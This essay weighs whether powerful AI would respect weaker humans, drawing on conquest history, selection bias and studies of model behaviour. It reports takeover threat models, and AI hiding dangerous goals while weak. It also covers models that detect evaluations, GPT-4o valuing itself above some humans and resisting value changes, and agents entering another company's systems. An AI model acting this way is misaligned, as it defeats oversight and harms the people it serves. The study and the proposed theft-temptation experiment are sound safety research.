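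Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to study, and they have some moral concern for weaker parties. Christiano therefore thinks it would be surprising if AI had none at all, or a million times less. People evolved a mixture of motives that produced some kindness to weak strangers, even though evolution did not select for that kindness directly. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for behaving kindly. He thinks this could leave them with a little real concern even if their main goals turned out badly. He is far from confident that it will, and regards an AI takeover as extremely dangerous either way.

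Soares grants that an AI willing to spend even a trillionth of its resources on giving people what they want, in the right way, might leave them with a good future. But he thinks most of the difficulty is in getting an AI to do this in the right way. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers survived. It might care about what they would want after it had changed them, or prefer some other creature that was easier to please. Soares thinks there are a great many ways to care about the weak and that most of them would not keep humans alive and free. He doubts that even humans would care for a weaker species in the right way. If they met a young alien civilisation, he expects they would try to teach it friendship and other human values rather than just give it what it asked for.

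Christiano replied that ordinary people who wanted to help someone would notice if that person hated the help, and would try something else. Respecting what others want normally includes letting them run their own affairs, and nobody needs a perfect theory of human values to see that people do not want to die. Soares answered that the damage might come gradually, through changes that people accepted one at a time but would have rejected if they had seen where the changes would lead. He moved somewhat towards Christiano's view during the exchange, finding it more plausible than before that an AI would keep people alive and reshape them, though he still did not find that very comforting.

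### A share of the Sun

Rough figures for Yudkowsky's sunlight example show why a tiny amount of concern could be enough and how it could fail. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 of them. Suppose an AI controls all of the Sun's output and is willing to give up a fixed share of it for people.

| Share for people | Power | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
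| One millionth | 3.8 × 10^20 watts | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| One billionth | 3.8 × 10^17 watts | About twice the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| One trillionth | 3.8 × 10^14 watts | About 0.2 percent of Earth's sunlight, or 20 times the energy people now use |

With a millionth or a billionth, the AI could leave the Earth in sunlight and have power to spare. With a trillionth, leaving the Earth in sunlight would take about 450 times as much power as the AI was willing to give. It could still keep everyone alive by moving them into sealed buildings with artificial light, but most people would not choose to live there, and everyone would lose the oceans, forests and farms outside.

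The share of its resources that an AI would have to give up to keep people alive also depends on when it decides. Suppose that it has taken over the Earth but has not yet built anything in space. A millionth of the Earth's sunlight is about 20 watts per person, while a human body at rest needs roughly 100 watts in food. An AI that gave people only a millionth of its resources would therefore let them starve at this stage, even though the same share would make them rich after it had expanded into space. A patient AI could avoid this by leaving the Earth to people, since the Earth would be a small part of everything it expected to own one day. That would be harder if it had rivals, because an AI that left the Earth alone might fall behind one that did not. Competition could also eliminate AIs that used any resources on people, so even real concern might not last.

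Help given on the helper's terms can fail however much the helper spends. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to boarding schools that were supposed to prepare them for life among settlers. Many officials and teachers believed they were helping. Staff punished children for speaking their own languages, abuse was common, and at least 4,000 children died. This case is a problem for Christiano's reply, because the families could say exactly what they wanted. Many parents objected and some hid their children, but in 1920 the government amended the law so that it could force parents to send their children to school.

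## How AI resembles and differs from earlier stronger parties

An argument by analogy works only if its two cases are alike in the ways that matter. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example: governments regulate cigarettes, and AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI too. The argument from precedent likewise compares AI to conquerors. It fails if stronger parties generally behaved better than the famous cases suggest, or if AI differs from them in something that affected how they behaved.

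### The quality of the sample

Nobody has listed every case in history of a stronger party dealing with a weaker one, so people who argue about AI pick from the cases that historians have written about. Those are mostly cases where something dreadful happened, because historians seldom write books about, for example, a large town that left a smaller neighbour alone for three centuries.

Researchers on ethnic conflict have measured how badly this kind of selection can mislead. For years many of them used Minorities at Risk, a dataset of groups that faced discrimination or had already mobilised politically. The AMAR project's later *AMAR Sample Frame* lists 1,202 ethnic groups regardless of politics, more than 900 of which were missing from the older data. Birnir, Laitin and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the AMAR (All Minorities at Risk) Data*, studied a random sample of 74 missing groups,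 weighted to represent the rest. In the older data, 62 percent of minorities had rebelled against the state at some time since 1945. In the corrected sample, 29 percent had, and average scores for political, economic and cultural grievances were less than half as high.

The older data included nearly all the rebellions. An earlier check of 539 missing groups had found only 11 more. But the data left out many groups that didn't rebel, which makes violence look more common than it is. Birnir and colleagues imagine a country with 100 groups, of which researchers notice 20. Ten of those 20 are violent, so half of all groups seem violent when only a tenth are. A list of conquests could likewise include nearly every conquest and still exaggerate how often the strong rob the weak.

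Selection bias can also distort findings about causes. In the older data, groups with stronger economic grievances were not clearly more likely to have rebelled, but in the corrected sample they were. We should be equally cautious about the idea that weaker parties lose their rights when they lose their leverage, because a people that lost its leverage and suffered no harm would attract little attention.

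The record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits peoples who disappeared before anyone wrote about them. Even the neutral list requires a group to have at least 100,000 members or make up 1 percent of a country's population, which excludes many peoples whom conquerors reduced to a few thousand. Cases of quiet coexistence are probably the larger omission, but in many of them the weaker party had leverage, so they would be weak evidence of whether stronger parties respect weaker ones when they don't need to.

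The cases are also related to one another. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values. Few accounted for how neighbouring countries, or countries with a common ancestry, tend to resemble each other. Treating such countries as independent evidence produces too many false findings.

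Most of the cases in the debate about AI come from a few European countries and the states their settlers founded, between about 1500 and 1900, and some of these cases influenced others. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico, and New Zealand's supreme court relied on American rulings about Native land as early as 1847. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n cases with an average correlation of r with one another carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twelve cases with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore carry less information than two independent ones. The 0.5 is a guess, but it shows why it is useful to include cases that have little to do with European colonialism, such as Melos and the Mongols in China.

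A larger, better sample of historical cases would still include only human stronger parties. Human conquerors wanted glory, revenge and estates for their sons. Assadi told Filan that one very common kind of racism is simply wanting one's own people to have the land, regardless of the consequences. An AI might have none of these motives, but it might also lack the pity that led Las Casas to give up his encomienda. We can't tell from history whether lacking those motives would matter more than lacking pity, because no stronger party has ever lacked either.

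### Training the stronger party

People choose what an AI learns from, reward some of its behaviour, test it, and discard versions they dislike. The Cherokee had no such influence over Andrew Jackson's education. Of all the differences between AI and earlier stronger parties, this one gives the most reason for hope, because people could use their influence to give AI the moral concern that conquerors lacked.

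How much hope we can have that AI will respect human rights depends on how reliably training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but also produced a liking for ice cream. They expect AI's wants to be just as hard to predict. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "you do get what you train for." They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts all the numbers that determine what a neural network does, so it is more like a child's learning than like evolution. They say, for example, that a person who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

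If they are right, the comparison with conquerors is weak, because no weaker party ever had such control over what a stronger one came to want. The three run Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, and Assadi is its chief of staff. Several of the most hopeful people in this debate therefore have a financial interest in AI progress, though that does not make them wrong.

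The medieval Church taught that charging interest was a sin, but bankers such as the Medici earned it anyway by hiding it in the exchange rates on foreign bills. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect AI to exploit loopholes in a similar way, because nobody can write a goal or a law without them and a very capable system would be good at finding them. They also warn that an AI could learn a goal that fits everything it met in training but later turns out to differ from what its makers wanted. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes the industry as "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand."

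The sultans of medieval Egypt are a rough parallel to AI developers, because they trained soldiers who became stronger than they were. They bought boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, had them converted to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry, called mamluks, who were supposed to owe everything to their master. In 1250, months after the death of the sultan who had bought most of them, the mamluks murdered his son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. The training partly worked. They remained Muslims and defended the country against the Mongols, but they did not stay loyal to the family that had trained them. The boys already had human ambitions when their training began. AI developers start shaping a system at an earlier stage than that, which should give them more control, but they understand much less about what they are shaping.

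Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers will get only one try, because if an AI turns out badly once it is able to defeat humanity, it will do so. Barnett and colleagues answer that an AI could be far from powerless and still be far from able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, could not easily be switched off, but it could not easily conquer anyone either. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix faults while AI is at that stage, as engineers did with cars and planes. Anyone who dismisses the history of conquest as a guide because AI is so new should be equally careful about this comparison.

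History supports the pessimists' view that a party's good behaviour while others have leverage over it does not show how it will behave once they lose that leverage. Britain sent the Haudenosaunee gifts for decades while France was nearby, and Amherst cut the gifts soon after France had lost. A party that still faces leverage has a reason to behave well whatever it wants. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI too weak to win would do best to hide any dangerous goals. Unlike the Haudenosaunee, developers can test a copy of the AI in an invented situation where it seems to have won already. That works only if the AI does not realise the situation is invented.

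### What human writing teaches

Language models start by learning to predict a huge amount of human writing. That writing includes Jefferson's letter about driving tribes into debt, Las Casas's attacks on Spanish cruelty, the slave codes, and the petitions against those codes. Developers then train the models towards a particular character, using material they have mostly learned already.

AI that learns from people could turn out better or worse than AI that learned from nothing human. Bengio and colleagues worry that AI imitating people would pick up our instinct for self-preservation and our moral flaws, which would be far more dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. But most recent writing about conquest condemns it. Writing also records what people say they believe more fully than what they do. Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, yet he enslaved more than 600 people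 over his life. An AI that took his sentence at face value would treat people better than he did, but one that also learned from his conduct might profess equality and still behave like him.

Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests and antisemitic posts, as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that these were all recognisably human failings. A comment in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* disagrees, citing a chatbot that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Human history, including its conquests, is a fairly good guide to AI if AI's faults are human. If they are alien, the history of conquest is a poor guide, but hopes based on human kindness are also poorly founded.

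### Speech and law

Cortés and the British settlers arrived from outside with their own laws. AI systems are developing inside human institutions and can negotiate in human languages. Both facts favour people somewhat, but the Cherokee and the palawa could also talk with the stronger party, and that only made an agreement possible.

Assadi gave Filan another reason to expect AIs to treat people better than people treat animals. Animals do not follow any rule against killing, so people break no shared rule when they kill them, but people and AIs could both follow such a rule. Filan objected that people eat many animals that never kill a human. Assadi accepted that the protection from a shared rule would depend on how people behaved, and was not at all optimistic about a world in which people carried out terrorist attacks on AIs.

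The law currently treats AI mainly as property. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should hold off for now. Software already makes binding trades, but the law treats it as a tool and holds its user responsible. Some scholars compare AI to a Roman slave with a *peculium*, a fund the slave could trade with although he was not a legal person. An AI in that position would learn how property works without owning any, so it would lack the stake in property law that Assadi's argument requires.

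Chesterman notes that enslaved people, women and Indigenous peoples became full legal persons only through moral and political struggle. He suggests that people, who now ask whether to recognise AI, may eventually have to ask whether AI will recognise them. They would then be petitioning under laws they had written but could no longer enforce.

### Needing land but not workers

People will lose leverage as AI makes their work less necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they could lose their influence this way even if no AI ever attacked anyone. According to the paper, governments and markets serve people largely because they depend on people. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend rights. Firms need customers, and most customers have money because other firms need workers.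 Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century. If AI takes over the work, the fighting and the administration, all these reasons to serve people weaken at about the same time.

In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even as the economy booms. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

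Part of the evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Qatar, for example, gives its citizens free health care and well-paid state jobs but little say in government. Norway, by contrast, has remained a democracy since it struck oil in 1969, though its democracy was already well established by then. Norwegians also still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway has not yet shown how a state behaves when it needs none of these things.

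*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while the economy still needed people, the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe would stop too. But after the advances of 2026, there is little reason to count on progress stopping in time.

Bengio and colleagues compare AI to an invasive species. A predator depends on its prey, but an invasive species competes with the native one for the same place in the environment, and developers are designing AI to do what people do. Grey squirrels from North America, for example, have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales since the 1870s. They eat much of the same food and carry a virus that kills the reds. The comparison illustrates well how one species can ruin another without hostility. As evidence, it has the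 same selection problem as the history of conquest, because people generally call a species invasive only when it does harm, and most introduced species cause little trouble. AI also differs from grey squirrels in that developers can try to train it to leave people what they need.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that agreements last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group. The Mapuche and Haudenosaunee treaties fit this pattern. But Bengio and colleagues do not count cases, so the doubts about the sample apply here too.

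An AI that wanted materials would probably threaten property before lives. Assadi remarked to Filan that most of the matter people control is outside their bodies, so an AI would give up very little by leaving their bodies alone. Filan answered that people need some of that other matter to stay alive.

### Many copies of one mind

Earlier stronger parties were rarely united. Spanish conquerors fought each other in Peru, and Britain and France competed for the friendship of the Haudenosaunee. An AI can run as many copies of itself as its computers allow, and because the copies share the same training, they would tend to make the same choices.

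Suppose ten AI systems each have a 30 percent chance of being willing to defend people. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is willing is 97 percent. If they are perfect copies, they will all make the same choice, so the chance is only 30 percent. Copying can also protect people. In Filan's example of 100 AIs that might each rob people, the chance that at least one does so would fall from 39 percent to 0.5 percent if all 100 were perfect copies. Copying makes it less likely that one AI will defend or rob people when the others do not, so the outcome is closer to all or nothing. Real copies would become somewhat different as they did different jobs, which would weaken this effect.

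Different AIs might also cooperate in ways that people cannot. Language lets humans coordinate far better than other animals, and Filan thinks it would be a strange coincidence if no other great advances remained. The most convincing candidate that he and Assadi discussed was accurately simulating another mind. Assadi would like to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand situations to see whether he would commit fraud. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to trust each other without courts, and such simulations would give them another way to do so. Assadi expects some weaker AIs to lack this ability too, which would leave them out along with people.

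### Where dissent would come from

Many past reforms began with people inside the stronger group. Las Casas and Sydney Possuelo each took part in practices he later fought, and changed his mind after seeing their effects.

Stronger parties have also been limited by their own people refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that even a dictator needs human soldiers and officials, who can question or disobey an order. In August 1991 a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. Replacing such people with machines that always obeyed would remove this check long before any AI held power of its own.

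Among AIs, dissent might come from models that rival companies had trained differently, or from a copy that had worked with people for years, if it could keep learning on the job. Like Britain's abolitionists, the dissenters would also need some leverage over the others, such as the ability to withhold their labour or consent.

Bengio and colleagues propose deliberately building a check on other AIs. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events but pursue no goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely another AI's planned action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. It could refuse, as the Soviet unit did, but it could not campaign as Las Casas did. It would also protect people only while somebody with power kept it switched on.

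Customers may not want an AI that dissents. Kulveit and colleagues say one attraction of AI officials is that they would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. An AI with Las Casas's conscience would be hard to sell to someone who, like the encomienda owners, profited from forced labor. Such an AI would also worry many safety researchers, because it might one day defy orders for bad reasons as well as good ones.

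### How far the record should move a belief

The numbers below illustrate how much this history should change a reader's mind about AI. They are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that, before looking at any history, someone thinks powerful minds are equally likely to generally respect the weak or generally disregard them. She then decides that a record like the actual one is three times as likely if powerful minds generally disregard the weak. The odds against respect rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so the probability she gives to respect falls from 50 percent to 25 percent.

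That calculation assumes that AI will behave as powerful minds generally do. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that AI is too different for the record to apply. If it is too different, her hope should stay at 50 percent. Averaging that with the 25 percent from the earlier calculation gives 37.5 percent. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger evidence.

| How many times likelier the record is if powerful minds disregard the weak | Hope if the record applies to AI | Hope with an even chance that it has no bearing |
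|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% |
| 99 | 1% | 25.5% |

The last column never falls below 25 percent, however strong the evidence gets. More examples of conquest would make her surer about how humans behave, but not about whether AI is like humans in the relevant ways.

The faults in the sample affect which row she should use. If she had twelve cases, each three times as likely under disregard, and treated them as independent, she would multiply twelve 3s together and get a ratio above 500,000. If the twelve cases provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the ratio is 9. Selection should lower it further, since historians would write about conquests even if the strong usually left the weak alone.

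Her starting point matters even more. With a ratio of 3 and an even chance that the historical record has no bearing on AI, someone who began 90 percent confident that AI would respect human rights would end at about 83 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent would end at about 7. They could accept every fact about the Cherokee and the palawa and still disagree almost as much as before. They would need evidence from AI systems themselves to come closer to agreement.

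## How current AI systems treat weaker parties

Researchers have begun to collect such evidence by giving AI models choices that affect someone who cannot object. Today's models do not rule over people, so in many of these tests the weaker party is an animal. The animal has no power over the model, although the company that trains the model does.

### Booking a bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models as travel agents that could search a catalogue and buy tickets. In one scenario, a user asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and did not mention animals. The catalogue offered a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and five options that harmed no animals, such as a flamenco show. Twelve other scenarios offered similar choices elsewhere. The researchers varied the prices,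 ratings and order of the options so that a model could not do well or badly just by picking the cheapest or the first.

A model choosing at random would have avoided harming animals 65 percent of the time, and no model did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 each scored 19 percent.

The comparison with chance probably makes the models look more callous than they are. In *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) wrote the harmful option to fit the request best, so a model that just tried to please the customer would usually book it. Many human travel agents might do the same, and the researchers say they are working on a test of human agents for comparison.

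In a second version, the models worked for a fictional company that said it favoured trips that were good for "the people, animals, and places" they touched. The company did not tell the models to avoid any particular activity. Every model chose harmful options less often than in the first version, by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 94 percent of the time. The models could evidently take animals into account, but mostly did so only when the company seemed to care. Some of the improvement may be plain obedience. Either way, this kind of concern protects a weaker party only while whoever instructs the AI cares about that party.

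Results also varied widely between activities. On average, the models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent and camel rides in Morocco 2 percent. They tended to do better on activities whose cruelty gets more attention in news stories, web searches and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58), though thirteen scenarios are too few to be sure. If the pattern is real, it is mildly good news for people, because people write far more about the mistreatment of humans than of camels.

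### Arguing about animals

Models show more concern for animals when someone asks them about animal welfare. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 1,088 conversations with each of seven models. A conversation might begin with a dog owner asking which anti-barking collar to buy. The researchers then asked the model directly about the animal's welfare and spent three turns arguing against its answer, for example by saying that most people don't agonise over such things. Another AI scored how firmly the model held its position, from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76, GPT-5.5 0.66 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.31.

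The models scored highest for defending pets (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40). Many people would rank them in the same order. Part of the gap may come from differences in the scenarios used for each group. When the researchers changed only the animal in a question, the average difference was just 0.027, though some of those swaps were between similar animals, such as crayfish and shrimp.

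The scores are also uncertain. Three experts who rated 40 of Claude's conversations scored its firmness 0.27 lower on average than the AI judge did, and they often disagreed with one another. An earlier Claude model wrote the scenarios, which may have helped Claude notice the animal's welfare in the opening question.

An older test, AnimalHarmBench, shows how hard it is to score moral concern. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes the first version, which had 4,350 questions. People had posted 1,850 of them on Reddit, and the researchers made the rest by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 templates. That version used the stronger party's law as its moral standard, so models lost points for helping with anything illegal, even rescuing animals, while intensive farming, which is legal, counted as neutral.

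Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* replaced the original benchmark with a smaller test that rates a model's reasoning on 13 criteria, such as whether it acknowledges evidence that an animal can feel pain. Among the leading models in its first results, GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.72 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest at 0.65.

Such a gap is hard to interpret. *An Empirical Review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* ran the new test on an Alibaba model after telling it either to follow Descartes, who is known for regarding animals as machines without minds, or to reject all discrimination between species. These instructions should have produced scores close to 0 and 1, but the scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. With no special instructions, the model scored 0.79, although it often recommended using animals for food and clothing without raising any concerns.

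In Sentient Futures' results, a small model from Meta had the lowest score, 0.555, but rose to 0.723 after another group trained it further on about 3,000 synthetic examples. A little training can therefore change what a model writes about animals, which bears on whether developers can teach AI to care about the weak. The test did not measure what the model would do to animals.

### When ability decides who counts

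In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models about 1,000 remarks that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86 percent of the remarks as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but judged only 34 percent morally wrong. The models tested are now well over a year old.

The researchers then gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had earlier put to people. When two boats were sinking, the models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, and they did so more consistently than human adults. But when a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine and the question described them as equally intelligent, no model preferred the human. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five of the seven favoured it. The human participants favoured the human in every case.

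This pattern is encouraging for clever animals, but it is worrying for people because a mind that gives priority to the more capable being might put a superintelligence before people, just as it would save people before pigs. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have focused on intelligence only because the question drew attention to it. The dilemmas were probably also in the models' training data.

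### Human lives and AI interests

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured more directly how much AI models value humans compared with AIs. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money, and gave each outcome the score that best predicted the choices. The scores imply exchange rates. For example, if a model is as willing to save ten people in one country as one person in another, its exchange rate between them is ten to one. Judging by its choices, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of some humans. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed but, more reassuringly, tended to reject outcomes that gave an AI power through physical force.

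Later work makes these exchange rates look much less stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models answer while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was about two and a half times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

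A ruler whose regard for human life changed with what he was writing would protect human rights poorly, even if his average opinion were good. Reasoning before answering may help AI models. A comment on *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that their exchange rates come much closer to one to one when they do this.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the method to 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It ranks people, companies and countries but does not compare humans with AIs. The finding about GPT-4o, an old model, is therefore weak evidence about its successors.

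### Choosing what other AIs wrote

AIs could also disadvantage people without placing a low value on them. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between products, or between academic papers, after reading one description written by a person and one by an AI. The models mostly chose the item the AI had described. People who made the same choices showed a weaker preference for the AI's text, which suggests that its quality doesn't fully explain the models' preference.

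The models may have chosen the AI-written texts because their style was familiar, not out of loyalty to other AIs, and a human seller could avoid the problem by having an AI rewrite her advertisement. Still, a similar bias in AI buyers would weaken Assadi's and Hanson's hope that people and AIs will stay mixed in the same markets. The AI-written texts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result needs repeating on current models.

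### Dividing money with a powerless partner

Several groups have had models play the dictator game. Brookins and DeBacker found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 split the money more evenly than people usually do. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models had $5 to $15 to divide, and those that reasoned before answering gave more after researchers prompted them to feel sad. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) used $100, and some of its prompts told the model that it was a "generous" or an "egoistic" decision maker.

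*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) points out that slight changes of wording can also affect how models play. In a related experiment, reported in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave 82 models a group vote in which each voter's own interest conflicted with the group's. They described the vote in two logically equivalent ways and asked each model 20 times per version. The models chose one option 4.3 percent of the time under one description and 68.8 percent under the other.

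Even a stable result would be hard to apply to a model in a conqueror's position. A model has no use for $100, so giving it away is no sacrifice. These games also let the model give money but not take it, and human players became much less generous when List allowed them to take.

### From answers to conduct

Most of these tests record what a model says, which may differ from what it does. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. The travel agents are an example, since Woodward and colleagues note that such models can explain what is wrong with bullfighting when asked. Agents have also crossed boundaries in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had entered another company's systems in July.

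The models in these tests also had no real advantage over anyone who could retrain them or switch them off. Like Britain's gifts to the Haudenosaunee, their good behaviour might not last if the other side lost its leverage.

Needham and colleagues also found in 2025 that language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that recent reasoning models might then give less speciesist answers than they would in ordinary use. Brazilek and colleagues found no sign in 3,120 transcripts that their travel agents suspected a test, but transcripts show only the suspicions that a model writes down.

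### A better experiment

A more informative test would let a capable agent gain by taking a weaker party's recognised property without penalty. Suppose an AI agent runs a computer system that human volunteers use for a month of real work. Each volunteer has an account of computing time, which the system's rules list as theirs. The agent can move time between accounts, it could do more with extra time, and as far as it can tell, nobody checks the transfers. When the experiment ended, the researchers would return anything the agent took.

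The gain would have to match the agent's preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* could help identify them, because it measured which tasks 20 models chose. The models had similar preferences, and almost always chose questions designed to invite leisure over questions that people had written. If the agent took computing time, researchers could let it spend that time on the tasks it preferred most.

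Researchers could then vary the volunteers' leverage. In half of the runs, a volunteer could complain to someone able to shut the agent down, and in the other half complaints would have no effect. If the agent took from 2 percent of accounts when complaints could lead to a shutdown and 30 percent when they could not, the threat would explain most of its restraint. If it took equally little in both cases, the threat would not explain its restraint. The system should also contain some computing time that belongs to nobody, because an agent that left even that alone might not have wanted more.

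The researchers could also raise the gain from stealing in steps to find how large it must be before the agent steals, and make some volunteers useful to the agent and others not. Rare thefts would take many runs to detect. If an agent steals nothing in n independent runs, one can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of theft is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the 0.5 percent in Filan's example would therefore take about 600 runs without a theft.

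The researchers would learn more from a theft than from no theft, because an agent that left every account alone might have guessed that someone was watching or thought a month's computing time too little to be worth stealing.
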